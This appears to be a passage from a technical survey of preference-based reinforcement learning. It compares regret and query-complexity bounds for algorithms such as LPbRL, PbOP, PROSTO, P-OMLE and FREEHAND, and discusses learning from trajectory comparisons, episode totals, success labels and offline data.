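Ignoring logarithmic factors, the main terms of the regret bound are κd√K and BWd√K. The numbers of states and actions do not appear, and the horizon matters only through B and κ. In the running example, the bound falls below the regret of always playing "safe" only after about seven billion episodes, so it is useful for showing how regret grows with K and d but not for predicting how large the regret will be.

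The abstract instead gives SHd√K, again without logarithmic factors. The H could stand for the bound on features, which can be proportional to the horizon. The S may be a leftover symbol for the bound on the weights rather than the number of states, since Pacchiano and colleagues also write S where W belongs in two formulas in the main text.

If the learner does not know the transitions, it estimates them from the frequencies it has observed and calculates φ(π) as if the estimates were exact. To allow for errors, it gives each policy a bonus equal to the expected sum, over the steps of a run, of terms proportional to 1/√N(s,a), where N(s,a) is the number of times it has taken action a in state s. The bonus makes policies harder to discard. It also counts towards the choice of the next pair, so the learner may run a policy because it visits unfamiliar states, even if the score of the run is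 no longer in doubt. A step-by-step bonus works here because the learner observes every transition separately.

The theorem for this case gives a regret of order

κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2) · S√(AdK).

The abstract states the bound as (√d + H² + S)√(dK) + √(SAHK), which omits κ and several factors of A, S and H. With ten states, five actions, ten steps and ten features, the theorem's bound is about twelve times as large as the abstract's, even with κ set to 1. The theorem's bound is safer to use because it is the one the proof derives.

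### The same idea without a score

Chen and colleagues extend this approach to judges whose preferences need not come from any score. Their algorithm, Preference-based Optimistic Planning (PbOP), assumes only that the preference function f(τ₁,τ₂) and the transition probabilities each belong to a known class of functions. It estimates f by least squares, choosing the function in the class whose probabilities best fit the answers received. It then keeps every function whose predictions for past pairs are close enough to the estimate's. It measures uncertainty about a new pair by the largest disagreement between any two remaining functions.

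Methods that use observed rewards check a transition model by how well it predicts the value of the next state. The learner here has no values to predict, so Chen and colleagues check the model against an artificial value function. They choose this function separately for each state and action so that the plausible transition models' predictions of it differ as much as possible.

The rest follows LPbRL. A policy stays in the running if, with the benefit of the doubt, it wins at least half its comparisons against every other policy. The learner runs the pair with the greatest total uncertainty about preferences and transitions. Chen and colleagues bound the preference regret, measured against a von Neumann winner, by a quantity of order

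√(d_P · HK · log N_P) + √(d_T · K · log N_T).

d_P and d_T are the eluder dimensions of the transition class and the preference class. N_P and N_T are their covering numbers, the number of functions needed to approximate every function in each class to within 1/K. The bound can therefore be finite even if the process has infinitely many states. When both classes are linear, with p and d features respectively, the bound becomes p√(HK) + d√K up to logarithmic factors.

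κ does not appear in this bound, but it returns when the judge is logistic, because the squared slope ratio in the eluder dimension is then (κ/4)². The preference term is of order κd√K, as in LPbRL.

A variant runs n policies per episode and asks the judge to compare every pair. For the same total number of runs, this reduces the preference term by a factor of about √n and leaves the transition term unchanged. But with n = 10, the judge must make 45 comparisons per episode, nine times as many as when the same runs are compared in separate pairs. The variant is worthwhile if runs are hard to obtain and judgments are easy to obtain, which Chen and colleagues suggest is sometimes the case in robotics.

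### Why these searches are impractical

LPbRL and PbOP both have to check every policy against every other and then find the most uncertain pair among those that remain. With ten states, five actions and ten steps, there are 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic Markov policies, about 8 · 10⁶⁹. There are far more history-dependent policies. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is computationally inefficient and attribute this to scores that depend on the whole history.

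Wu and Sun (2023) argue in *Making RL with Preference-based Feedback Efficient via Randomization* that restricting scores to sums of step rewards does not solve the problem. The Bellman equations can be used to maximise a sum over steps, but the uncertainty u is the length of a sum of vectors. In the two-step task with w and −w, for example, whether the second action adds to the uncertainty or cancels it depends on the first. For any fixed direction in feature space, the learner could use ordinary planning to find the two policies that lie furthest apart in that direction. But the right direction is unknown, and the number of directions to try grows exponentially with the number of features.

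### Random noise instead of a search

Wu and Sun replace the search with random noise. In each episode, their algorithm adds a random vector to the estimated reward weights and plans as if the result were the true reward. The noise is normal, with covariance proportional to the inverse of a matrix like Λ, so it is large in directions about which the judge's answers give little information.

In the two-step task, a single random draw of w decides both actions. If the draw is positive, the policy adds w twice, and if it is negative, the policy adds −w twice, so the learner never chooses the run that cancels to 0. In general, if two runs differ by the feature vector x, the noise changes the predicted difference in their scores by a random amount with standard deviation proportional to √(xᵀΛ⁻¹x), the uncertainty that LPbRL tries to maximise. But each noisy weight vector defines an ordinary reward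 for each step, so the learner can use the Bellman equations instead of searching over policies.

The algorithm assumes a linear Markov decision process, in which the reward and the transition probabilities are both linear in d known features of the state and action. Processes with finitely many states and actions are a special case with d = SA. An episode proceeds as follows:

1. Estimate the reward weights by maximum likelihood from past answers, and add noise.
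2. Work backwards from the last step. At each step, estimate the value of what follows by linear regression on past transitions, and add noise to this estimate too.
3. Where the data about a state and action are very thin, replace the estimate with the largest return still possible. Otherwise the noise could make it absurdly large.
4. Run the policy that takes the best-looking action everywhere, and run the previous episode's policy again beside it.
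5. Ask the judge only if the comparison is uncertain enough.

Reusing the previous policy as the second policy simplifies the analysis, because the second policy's regret over all episodes is essentially the first policy's regret shifted by one episode. It also gives the judge two different runs to compare. If both runs come from the same policy, as in the experiments of Christiano et al., they become more alike as the policy becomes deterministic. For this reason, Wu and Sun recommend pairing a new policy with an older one.

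The learner calculates how much two randomly drawn noisy weight vectors would disagree, on average, about the difference in score between the two runs. It asks the judge only if this average exceeds a threshold ε. If the noise has covariance s²Λ⁻¹, the average disagreement is about 1.13 · s√(xᵀΛ⁻¹x). After n questions about the same pair of trajectories, this is roughly 1.13s/√n, so with s = 1 and ε = 0.1, the learner stops asking after about 127 questions. It never asks when both runs end in M, since x is then 0. A lower threshold requires more questions but leaves smaller errors in the learned reward. Wu and Sun justify the rule by noting that human judgement is expensive and that the developers of InstructGPT, an early language model trained on comparisons, had only about 30,000 pieces of human feedback.

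Wu and Sun prove that their algorithm's regret grows more slowly than K in the worst case, that it runs in polynomial time, and that its trade-off between regret and the number of questions is close to the best possible. No earlier algorithm for trajectory comparisons combined sublinear worst-case regret with efficient computation, even for finitely many states. The method differs from dueling posterior sampling mainly in its proven guarantees, since both plan for a randomly drawn reward. For non-linear models, Wu and Sun return to posterior sampling itself and bound the average regret over the prior. That version assumes the learner can compute the posterior distributions, which is hard for complicated models.

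### Smooth rewards in continuous spaces

Pavlovic and colleagues apply the idea to their kernel model, in which rewards and transitions vary smoothly over a continuous space. In PROSTO, the learner adds a random smooth function to the estimated reward and plans with the sum. It computes both policies in a pair anew, with independent noise for each, and the judge answers in every episode. For transitions, PROSTO uses an ordinary bonus at each step.

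A kernel model amounts to a linear model with infinitely many features, of which the later ones matter less and less. The importance of feature j, called its eigenvalue, is at most proportional to j⁻ᵐ for some m > 1. For large K, the regret bound is of order

κ · H^(5/2) · K^(1 − (m−1)²/(2m(m+1))),

up to logarithmic factors. With eigenvalue decay m = 6, the exponent is 1 − 25/84, so regret grows as about K^0.70. As m increases, the exponent approaches ½, the value for linear models. As m approaches 1, it approaches 1, and the guarantee becomes empty.

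For the commonly used Matérn kernels, m = 2ν/D + 1, where ν measures smoothness and D is the combined number of state and action dimensions. With ν = 2.5, one dimension gives m = 6, but five dimensions give m = 2 and an exponent of 0.92. Under the bound, halving the average regret per episode then takes about 4,100 times as many episodes, compared with ten times at m = 6 and four times when regret grows as √K.

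The rate is slow partly because the model has infinitely many features. The learner's confidence limits have to hold for every value function it might compute, and they widen with the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different ones. In a kernel model this logarithm can grow as a power of K, whereas in a linear model it grows only as log K. Pavlovic and colleagues keep the logarithm down with a growing regularisation penalty, which introduces some bias. They don't know whether a better rate is possible. The best methods for observed rewards divide the space into small regions and learn each one separately, which does not work here because a single answer concerns a run through many regions.

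PROSTO's running time is polynomial in K. According to Pavlovic and colleagues, the only earlier method with sublinear regret for all Matérn kernels has no known polynomial-time implementation, even though it receives a reward at every step.

The factor κ, about 22,000 when returns can differ by 10, remains a serious weakness. It appears partly because matrices such as Λ measure the information in each comparison by the feature difference alone. For feature differences of the same size, a comparison between runs with equal returns gives about 5,500 times as much information about a small change in the weights as one between runs whose returns differ by 10. The proofs assume the worst case, in which every comparison comes from the flattest part of the link. A learner that weighted each comparison by the slope there, and preferred pairs with similar returns, could in principle do much better.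 Such pairs may be common late in learning, when both policies are nearly optimal.

### A query planner for robots

The algorithms so far have strong guarantees but few experiments. In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) start with practical tasks, such as opening doors or hammering nails with simulated robot arms. Their learner trains separate groups of neural networks to predict rewards, the next state and long-term value. It treats a prediction as uncertain when the networks in that group disagree.

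Before each action, the learner scores many possible action sequences. Each score is the sum of the predicted rewards over a short planning horizon, the predicted value of the final state, and a bonus for uncertainty in each of the three kinds of prediction. The learner takes the first action of the highest-scoring sequence and then plans again. It adjusts the weights of the bonuses automatically. Once it has used up its budget of comparisons, it stops planning and follows a policy it trained along the way.

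The learner uses a separate rule to choose which pairs of segments the judge compares. It ranks pairs from all the behaviour it has stored, favouring those with high predicted reward and high uncertainty about the reward. The judge therefore spends little time on behaviour that is uncertain but obviously poor.

Nabail and colleagues tested the method on ten tasks from the Meta-World benchmark, with 5 to 15 training runs per task. They averaged the success rate over all of training, so methods that learn early score higher. Their method averaged 76.1%, compared with 62.6% for the same system without uncertainty bonuses or the question rule, and 60.8% and 61.6% for two earlier methods that do not plan. It came first on nine of the ten tasks, although it averaged only 30% on hammering.

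They also removed one component at a time, with five training runs for each variant. The average fell to 69.3% without the question rule and to 69.8% without the bonus for uncertain transitions. Removing the bonus for uncertain rewards made little difference, leaving the average at 75.5%. This suggests that the choice of questions did more to resolve doubts about the reward than the choice of actions, but results varied so much between runs that small differences are weak evidence. The judge was a program that compared the true rewards, so the experiments do not show how well the method handles human errors.

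The paper includes a regret bound for an idealised version, of order H³√K(Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) plus the accumulated errors in the value estimates. Here H is the planning horizon, and Γ_d and Γ_r measure how much the learner could still find out about transitions and rewards. The bound assumes that the planner always finds the best sequence and that the reward model's uncertainty estimates are reliable. The second assumption includes much of what the other proofs have to show, which is that one-bit answers determine the reward. Nabail and colleagues concede that the theory could make the role of preferences more explicit, and that neural networks may not behave like the Gaussian processes it assumes.

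The table lists the guarantees, omitting constants and most logarithmic factors. PbOP's bound is on preference regret, so it is not directly comparable with the others.

| Algorithm | Setting | Main assumption | Regret | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling | Finite states and actions | Linear link, returns add up over steps | S√(AHK), asymptotic and averaged over a prior | Plans for two random draws per episode |
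| PPS | Finite, with a simulator | Higher value means more wins; strong stochastic transitivity | No regret bound; H²SA/ε² comparisons to come within ε of the best | Polynomial |
| LPbRL, known transitions | Finite, d trajectory features | Logistic link, linear score | (κ + BW)d√K | Search over all policies |
| LPbRL, unknown transitions | Finite, d trajectory features | Logistic link, linear score | κd√K + H²√(SAdK) + H^(3/2) · S√(AdK) | Search over all policies |
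| PbOP | Possibly infinite | Preferences and transitions in known function classes | √(d_P · HK · log N_P) + √(d_T · K · log N_T) | Search over all policies |
| Wu and Sun's linear algorithm | Possibly infinite, d step features | Known link with slope at least 1/κ; linear rewards and transitions | Sublinear in K, polynomial in κ | Polynomial for a logistic link |
| PROSTO | Continuous | Logistic link, kernel with eigenvalue decay m | κH^(5/2) · K^(1 − (m−1)²/(2m(m+1))) | Polynomial in K |
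| UBP2, idealised | Continuous, discounted | Reliable uncertainty estimates, perfect planner | H³√K(Γ_d^(3/2) + Γ_r^(3/2)) plus value errors | Approximate planning with neural networks |

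## Are comparisons harder to learn from than numerical rewards?

A learner that compares whole runs gets feedback once per episode instead of after every step, and that feedback is one bit instead of a number. To measure the effect of each difference separately, theorists also study a learner that receives one number at the end of each episode.

In the running example, all the reward comes at step 2, so a run's total is as informative as its separate rewards, and learning is harder only because the learner receives a bit instead of a number. The difference looks extreme because the example's rewards contain no noise. If M instead gave a reward of 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, its average reward would stay the same, but a learner that saw the rewards would need about 84 visits to M to estimate the advantage of "risky" with a standard error of 0.05. A learner with comparisons needs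 1,700 episodes, about 20 times as many.

### One number per episode

Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, study a learner that sees the states and actions of each run and then the sum of its rewards. This sum is the dot product of the run's visit counts and the unknown rewards, plus noise, so the learner can estimate the rewards by least squares:

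r̂ = (λI + Σ dᵢdᵢᵀ)⁻¹ Σ Vᵢdᵢ,

where dᵢ contains the visit counts in episode i and Vᵢ is the observed total. Novoseller and colleagues' regression for comparisons has the same form. Totals also reveal the overall level of the rewards, which comparisons hide. The learner finds out that "safe, then M" is worth 0.3, although it still cannot divide the 0.3 between the action and the state.

The drawback is that each total contains the noise of all H steps. With S states, A actions and a stationary process, Efroni and colleagues prove regret of order S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K for an efficient algorithm, assuming SA ≥ H. With a reward at each step, the best possible order is H√(SAK). For ten states, five actions and ten steps, the first expression is 500 times the second. The true gap may be much smaller, because no one has shown that the larger figure is unavoidable. Efroni and colleagues attribute a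 factor of √(SA) to the random noise that makes their algorithm efficient, and another √S to the unknown transitions.

The effect of seeing only each episode's total is known more exactly when an adversary chooses new losses (negative rewards) in every episode and the learner knows the transitions. Lancewicki and Mansour (2025) prove in *Near-optimal Regret Using Policy Optimization in Online MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* that the best possible regret is then of order H²√(SAK) if SA ≥ H², compared with H√(SAK) when the learner sees each step's loss. Seeing only totals therefore multiplies regret by H, so reaching a given average regret takes H² times as many episodes.

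The lower bound uses a process that moves to a random state after the first step and stays there. In each state, the learner has to find the best of A actions for every remaining step, but sees only the sum of the losses. An adversary can make the losses at all steps rise and fall together, so the total can be H times as noisy as one loss. An earlier result gives regret of order H²√(An) for n episodes of this problem. Each of the S states occurs in about K/S of the K episodes and contributes H²√(AK/S), for a total of H²√(SAK).

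The matching algorithm estimates U, the expected total loss of an episode that takes a given action in a given state at a given step. It can do this from episode totals alone, without dividing them between steps. U equals the Q-function plus the expected loss from earlier steps. Under a Markov policy, that earlier loss doesn't depend on the current action, so two actions in the same state differ by the same amount in U as in Q. The algorithm gradually shifts probability towards actions with lower estimates of U.

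| Setting | Regret with a reward at each step | Regret with only the total |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial losses, known transitions | H√(SAK), optimal | H²√(SAK), optimal if SA ≥ H² |
| Adversarial losses, unknown transitions | H²S√(AK), best known | H³S√(AK), proven by Lancewicki and Mansour |
| Random rewards, stationary process, unknown transitions | H√(SAK), optimal | S²A^(3/2)H^(3/2)√K, proven by Efroni and colleagues |

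*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) extends these results to linear Markov decision processes, which can have infinitely many states, and obtains regret of order √K. *Adapting to Stochastic and Adversarial Losses in Episodic MDPs* (Ito, Jamieson and colleagues, 2025) gives algorithms for known transitions whose regret grows as √K when an adversary chooses the losses, but only as log K when they are random.

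### When totals are nearly enough, and when they are not

*Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) allows much more general reward functions. Its bound depends on coverability, the smallest number C for which, at each step, some fixed distribution gives every state–action pair at least 1/C of the highest probability any policy can give it. In the running example, policies can reach M with probability up to 1, G up to 0.4 and B up to 0.6, and the coverability is the sum of these, 2. With finitely many states and actions, coverability is at most SA.

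If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the learner's function classes have about d parameters, on the order of CdH³/ε² episodes are enough to come within ε of the best policy. This is about H times as many as a comparable method needs when it receives a reward at each step. The learner has to choose its reward and value estimates together. If it fits the rewards first and then explores using that fit, the new data may never correct its errors.

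Chen, Jia and colleagues also construct two-step processes in which the reward function is easy to learn from rewards at each step but very hard to learn from totals. The transitions are known, and the rewards are a nonlinear function of d features. A learner that sees the reward at each step needs about d²/ε² episodes to reach an error of ε, while one that sees only totals needs a number of episodes exponential in d even for an error of 0.1. Learning from totals is as hard here as searching for a hidden direction in d-dimensional space when every action that points elsewhere earns nothing. This is consistent with their positive result, because coverability can be very large when there are many actions.

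### One label per episode

Chatterji and colleagues replace the total with the success-or-failure label described earlier. Their learner adds a bonus to the predicted success probability of runs with uncertain scores or unfamiliar transitions, then picks the policy with the highest resulting average. If each feature vector has length at most 1 and the weight vector has length at most W, the regret is of order

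[H√((H + S)SA) + H² + √(κd) · (d³ + W^(3/2))] · √K,

ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with K. For ten states, five actions, ten steps, ten features and W = 1, the bracket is about 7,600. Regret can never exceed K here, so the bound becomes informative only after more than 50 million episodes. Nearly all of this comes from the factor d³.

The flatness constant κ enters the bound of Chatterji and colleagues as √κ and the bound for LPbRL as κ. But the bounds apply to different kinds of regret. Chatterji and colleagues count lost successes, and where the link function is flat, a large drop in score reduces successes only slightly.

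Finding the optimistic policy can be computationally hard. An efficient version exists for features that add up over steps, if every direction in feature space has some policy whose runs extend noticeably in it. The regret of this version grows somewhat faster with K.

### From labels to comparisons

Chen and colleagues show in *Human-in-the-loop* that two labels are enough to simulate a comparison, although Chatterji and colleagues describe a label as weaker feedback than a comparison. The learner runs two policies and obtains a label for each run. If only one run succeeded, the learner records a preference for that run. If the labels agree, it tosses a fair coin to decide which run to record as preferred.

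Let p₁ and p₂ be the success probabilities of the two runs. The first run wins outright with probability p₁(1 − p₂), and the labels agree with probability p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂). The probability of recording a preference for the first run is therefore

p₁(1 − p₂) + ½[p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)] = ½ + ½(p₁ − p₂).

This is the linear link applied to the difference in success probability. Any algorithm that learns from comparisons can therefore also learn from labels, using two labelled runs for each comparison. So any lower bound on worst-case regret with labels also holds with comparisons, up to a constant factor.

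Chen and colleagues prove such a lower bound for labels. With p features for the transitions and d for the preferences, every algorithm has regret of order at least (p + d)√K on some process. The same bound therefore holds for comparisons. PbOP's upper bound is p√(HK) + d√K, so the two bounds match in d up to logarithmic factors, but their transition terms differ by a factor of √H, which is 10 when H = 100. Chen and colleagues suspect that a proof that takes better account of variances could lower the upper bound.

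The simulated judge's link has constant slope, so the lower bound does not show whether a large κ must make learning slow when the link is logistic.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

Wang and colleagues approach the problem from the other direction. They take an existing algorithm that expects numerical rewards and place a preference-to-reward interface between it and the judge. The interface first runs a random policy once and keeps the result as a fixed reference trajectory τ₀. It also maintains a set of plausible reward functions, which initially contains every function in a known class. When the algorithm requests the reward of a trajectory τ, the interface proceeds as follows:

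1. If it has labelled τ before, it returns the same label.
2. If all the plausible functions agree on R(τ) − R(τ₀) to within 2ε₀, it returns the difference that one of them predicts, without asking the judge.
3. Otherwise, it asks the judge m times to compare τ with τ₀. It returns the difference at which the link function matches the share of answers in favour of τ.
4. After asking, it discards the reward functions that fit the labels obtained from the judge too poorly.

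If the reference trajectory in the running example is "safe, then M", M receives the label 0 without any questions. For a standard error of 0.05, the interface needs about 1,800 questions to label G as roughly 0.7 and about 1,600 to label B as roughly −0.3. The algorithm can then run any number of further episodes without consulting the judge. All the labels are 0.3 too low, but this does not change the best policy.

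The main theorem concerns an algorithm that finds a policy within ε of the best in N episodes, even if every reward it receives is wrong by up to g. With the interface, it still needs only N episodes, and the number of comparisons is of order

d²κ²/g²,

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here d is the eluder dimension of the class of reward functions, enlarged to allow any constant shift. The permitted probability of failure doubles.

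One factor of d comes from the number of different trajectories the interface has to ask the judge about. Asking about a new trajectory resolves a real disagreement between plausible reward functions, and the eluder dimension limits how often this can happen. The remaining factor, dκ²/g², is the number of times the judge compares each of these trajectories with the reference. It includes another d because errors in about d labels add up when the interface tests a reward function against them.

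The requirement that the algorithm tolerate errors is mild in principle, because any algorithm can tolerate errors of about 1/N if it replaces each reward r by 2H with probability ½ + r/(4H) and by −2H otherwise. The average is still r, and a small error in r barely changes the distribution of the data the algorithm receives. But setting g = 1/N makes the number of comparisons grow as N². If N grows as 1/ε², the judge has to make on the order of 1/ε⁴ comparisons.

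### The bounds for finite processes

Standard algorithms for finite processes tolerate larger errors, of order ε/H. For one of them, Wang and colleagues obtain on the order of

- H³SA/ε² episodes and
- H²S²A²κ²/ε² comparisons.

The first figure, the number of episodes, matches the lower bound of Domingues and colleagues for learners that see rewards, so the interface needs no extra episodes. The second figure, the number of questions, can be far larger. For ten states, five actions and ten steps, with κ = 5.1, it is about 130 times the first. It does not depend on how many episodes the algorithm uses, but answering the questions may still take more effort than running the episodes.

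Both figures are for a judge who compares single state–action pairs by their immediate reward. The learner therefore doesn't have to divide credit between steps, and the result reflects only the loss of numerical rewards. If the judge compares whole trajectories, the interface produces one number per episode, so the underlying algorithm must learn from episode totals. The fair benchmark is then a learner that sees those totals, which faces the additional difficulties described above.

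Wang and colleagues considered two simpler designs. The first would ask the judge about every trajectory, so the number of questions would grow with the number of episodes and training would pause for each answer. The second would learn the entire reward function in advance, which would require visiting every part of the process that might matter and can be at least as hard as the original task. With the interface, the algorithm's exploration determines which trajectories need a label.

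### P-OMLE

For whole trajectories, Wang and colleagues also modify an existing algorithm directly. Preference-based optimistic maximum likelihood estimation, or P-OMLE, keeps every combination of rewards and transition probabilities under which the observed data are almost as likely as under the best-fitting one. In each round, it

1. chooses the policy and plausible model with the largest predicted advantage over the reference trajectory;
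2. runs that policy and asks the judge once to compare the result with the reference;
3. runs a small set of exploration policies, often just the chosen policy again, to learn about transitions;
4. removes the models that no longer fit.

P-OMLE uses each answer directly in the likelihood, so it does not need repeated answers to the same question to produce an accurate label. The original algorithm with the interface has a bound on comparisons of order d³κ²/ε², if the eluder dimensions with and without the constant shift are treated as equal. The corresponding term for P-OMLE is H²dκ² · log N_R/ε², where N_R is the number of reward functions in the class. Wang and colleagues describe this as an improvement from cubic to linear dependence on d.

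For linear rewards, the saving is smaller than this suggests. With d features, log N_R is about d for a suitably fine grid of weight vectors, so the term becomes H²d²κ²/ε². By these bounds, P-OMLE needs fewer comparisons only if d is larger than about H². P-OMLE also uses a comparison in every round, so it needs more of them when the transitions are complicated, whereas the interface's bound on comparisons depends only on the rewards.

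### Rankings and larger groups

A judge who ranks several trajectories provides more information per question. In the Plackett–Luce model, the judge fills the places of the ranking from the top. Each remaining trajectory τ takes the next place with probability

exp(βR(τ)) / Σ exp(βR(τ′)),

where the sum is over the trajectories that do not yet have a place. With two trajectories, this is the Bradley–Terry model. In the running example at β = 1, the ranking G, M, B has probability 0.536 · 0.574 = 0.308. Unlike three separate comparisons, a ranking cannot be circular.

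Wang and colleagues use a known property of the model. If we divide the n trajectories in a ranking into separate pairs, the order within each pair follows the Bradley–Terry model and is independent of the order in the other pairs. One ranking therefore provides n/2 independent comparisons, rounded down. The interface needs m comparisons of the same two trajectories, so it can submit n/2 copies of each for ranking. One ranking is enough if n is at least 2m, and otherwise about 2m/n rankings are enough. This reduces the total number of questions by a factor of order min(n, m).

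Wang and colleagues themselves doubt that this saving is real, because they think one person is unlikely to rank many copies of the same two items independently. Suppose a judge with β = 1 ranks five copies of G and five copies of M. The model gives only a 3% chance that all the copies of G come first, and much less than a 1% chance that all the copies of M do. In the other 97% of cases the copies are mixed, but a person who noticed that they were identical would be unlikely to rank them that way. The same doubt applies to the original interface, which relies on m independent answers to one question. Using many judges would help if they all shared the same hidden reward.

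In the n-wise comparisons of Chen and colleagues, the judge instead compares every pair of n runs separately. The √n saving mentioned earlier comes from the number of answers, which is about Kn²/2 in K episodes. In their analysis, the total uncertainty over all these pairs grows as the square root of the number of answers, and so as n√K. Each run belongs to n − 1 pairs, and the average uncertainty of those pairs limits its regret. The preference part of the total regret is therefore of order n√K · 2/(n − 1), which hardly depends on n when n is large. Since K episodes now contain nK runs instead of 2K, this part of the regret falls by a factor of order √n for a fixed number of runs. The calculation treats the answers about different pairs as separate random events. Chen and colleagues leave open the case in which the judge gives a single ranking.

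### How far does "no harder" hold?

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning from comparisons may be no harder than standard reinforcement learning. The theorem supports this for the number of episodes when the link is known and the algorithm can use the labels that the interface provides. However, the bound on the number of questions contains κ², which can grow exponentially with the horizon when the judge is logistic.

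The square may be an artifact of the proof, since the standard error formula given earlier suggests that a number of answers proportional to κ would be enough. But κ itself can grow exponentially.

The fixed reference makes the problem worse because a random policy will often produce a poor run, and every good run is then far ahead of it, where the link is flattest. Suppose the reference is worth 0 and two good runs are worth 9.9 and 10. Estimating the difference between the good runs with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 1,600 comparisons if they are compared directly, and about 34 million if each is compared with the reference. An interface that replaced its reference as the policy improved could avoid many of these extra comparisons, although the theorem does not cover such a change.

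Chen, Jia and colleagues also extend their result for totals to comparisons and obtain the same number of episodes, up to logarithmic factors and constants that depend on β. They again compare each new policy with a fixed reference policy. Because their returns lie between 0 and 1, these constants can depend strongly on the horizon H. If the reward at each step can be as large as 1, dividing returns by H to fit this range multiplies β by H, so κ still grows exponentially with H.

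The interface also needs the link function to convert the share of answers favoring a trajectory into a difference in return. If the shape of this function is unknown, it can be impossible to identify the best policy. A learner that observes total rewards directly does not have this problem.

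## What can be learned from comparisons already collected?

In the offline problem, a judge has already compared n pairs of trajectories from past runs of the process, and the learner must choose a policy without running the process or requesting more comparisons. Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, consider this problem especially relevant to learning from comparisons because human feedback is slow and expensive to collect.

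In the running example, suppose the dataset contains 1,000 comparisons of M with B and none that involpair G with either, perhaps because nobody kept records of runs that reached G. Suppose also that the learner knows the transition probabilities and that B is worth 0. At β = 1 the judge prefers M about 574 times, so the learner estimates that M is worth about 0.3. But G could be worth anything from 0 to 1, so "risky" could be worth anything from 0 to 0.4.

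An online learner could run "risky" until it reached G and then ask the judge. Offline, a cautious learner chooses "safe", which is worth 0.3 whatever G is worth. This loses 0.1, because "risky" is worth 0.4. But the learner cannot tell from the data that "risky" is better, since "safe" would be better if G were worth less than 0.75.

### Coverage

Coverage measures how well the data represent the runs of a target policy, usually the best one. There are two standard versions:

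- C_step is the largest value, over all steps, states and actions, of the probability that the target policy takes that action in that state at that step, divided by the same probability in the data.
- C_traj is the largest value, over all trajectories, of the trajectory's probability under the target policy divided by its probability in the data.

Lower numbers mean better coverage. Both numbers equal 1 if the data come from the target policy, and both are infinite for "always risky" if the data never contain G. If one run in ten takes "risky" and G appears as often as expected, both equal 10.

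C_traj can be much larger than C_step when an episode contains many choices. Suppose a task has one state, two actions and H steps, and each action in the data was chosen by a fair coin toss. For a target policy that always takes the first action, C_step is 2. But only one run in 2ᴴ matches the target at every step, so C_traj is 2ᴴ, or about a million when H = 20.

The learner may not need to see the target's exact runs, because the returns of other runs can determine theirs. Zhan and colleagues therefore define a coefficient that takes the possible rewards into account. For any candidate reward, consider its error in predicting the difference in return between two trajectories. Their coefficient, written C_R here, is the largest possible ratio of

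- the average error when comparing runs of the target policy with runs from a fixed reference distribution, to
- the root-mean-square error over pairs like those in the data.

If this ratio is small, a reward that fits the data must also be nearly accurate for the target. When the reference is the distribution of one of the two runs in each pair, C_R is at most √C_traj, and it can be far smaller. In the coin-toss task with returns that add up over steps, C_R² is at most H/2. For H = 20, this bound is 10, while C_traj is about a million.

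### Choosing by the worst case

Zhan and colleagues' algorithm, FREEHAND, makes the cautious choice precise. This approach is known as pessimism.

1. Fit the reward to the judge's answers by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every reward in the known class whose log-likelihood is within ζ of the maximum.
3. For each policy, find the kept reward that gives it the smallest lead over the reference, where the lead is the policy's value minus the reference's average return.
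4. Choose the policy whose smallest lead is largest.

Suppose the learner in the running example already knows that M is 0.3 above B, and the dataset contains some comparisons of G with M. If the reference is "always safe", the lead of "risky" is 0.4 times the difference between G and M, minus 0.18, so it is positive only if G is more than 0.45 above M. After 100 comparisons in which the judge prefers G at the expected rate, the best estimate of the difference is 0.7, but with ζ = 2 the learner still cannot rule out values as low as about 0.28, so it chooses "safe". It switches to "risky" after about 280 comparisons, when it can rule out every difference below 0.45.

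The reference is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences between actions. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) give the example of two actions with features (1, 1) and (1, 0). The first feature cancels in every comparison, so its weight remains unknown. Without a reference, uncertainty about this weight counts against both actions, even though it does not affect which is better. Subtracting one action's features from both removes this uncertainty. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as the reference.

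The guarantee follows from two inequalities. If the true reward is among those kept, the chosen policy's true lead is at least its worst-case lead. That worst-case lead is at least the target's, because the algorithm chose the policy with the largest worst-case lead. So the chosen policy falls short of the target by at most the difference between the target's true lead and its worst-case lead. Only the target needs good coverage, and the learner does not need to know which policy is the target.

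With probability at least 1 − δ, the shortfall is at most of order

C_R · κ · √(log(N_R/δ)/n),

where κ is the flatness constant and N_R is the number of reward functions needed to approximate the class closely, so log N_R is again about d for linear rewards with d features. If the target is the reference itself, C_R is 0. A learner that uses the runs in the data as the reference therefore does at least as well, on average, as the behaviour that produced them.

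Finding the policy with the best worst case is computationally hard in general. Zhan and colleagues suggest an approximation that replaces the strict limit ζ with a penalty on rewards that fit the answers badly. The learner alternates between adjusting the policy to increase its lead and adjusting the reward to reduce that lead.

If the learner does not know the transition probabilities, it also keeps every transition model that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and takes the worst case over both. This adds a second error term, which coverage of single steps is enough to control because the data record every transition separately.

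They also consider judges who compare two actions in the same state, assuming the best possible continuation after each. The learner can then fit the advantages of actions and take the action with the highest estimate, without pessimism. The data must cover the states that the best policy visits, and one of the two compared actions must range over all the alternatives. If the best action is always better by some fixed margin, the number of comparisons needed grows as 1/ε instead of 1/ε². The flatness constant also depends on differences between actions, which can be much smaller than differences between whole runs.

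### Why the best-fitting reward can mislead

Zhu and colleagues show that a learner that maximizes the best-fitting reward can fail however large the dataset is. In their four-action problem, this learner's expected shortfall is at least 0.1 for every number of comparisons n above 1. On the same data, a pessimistic learner's shortfall shrinks as 1/√n.

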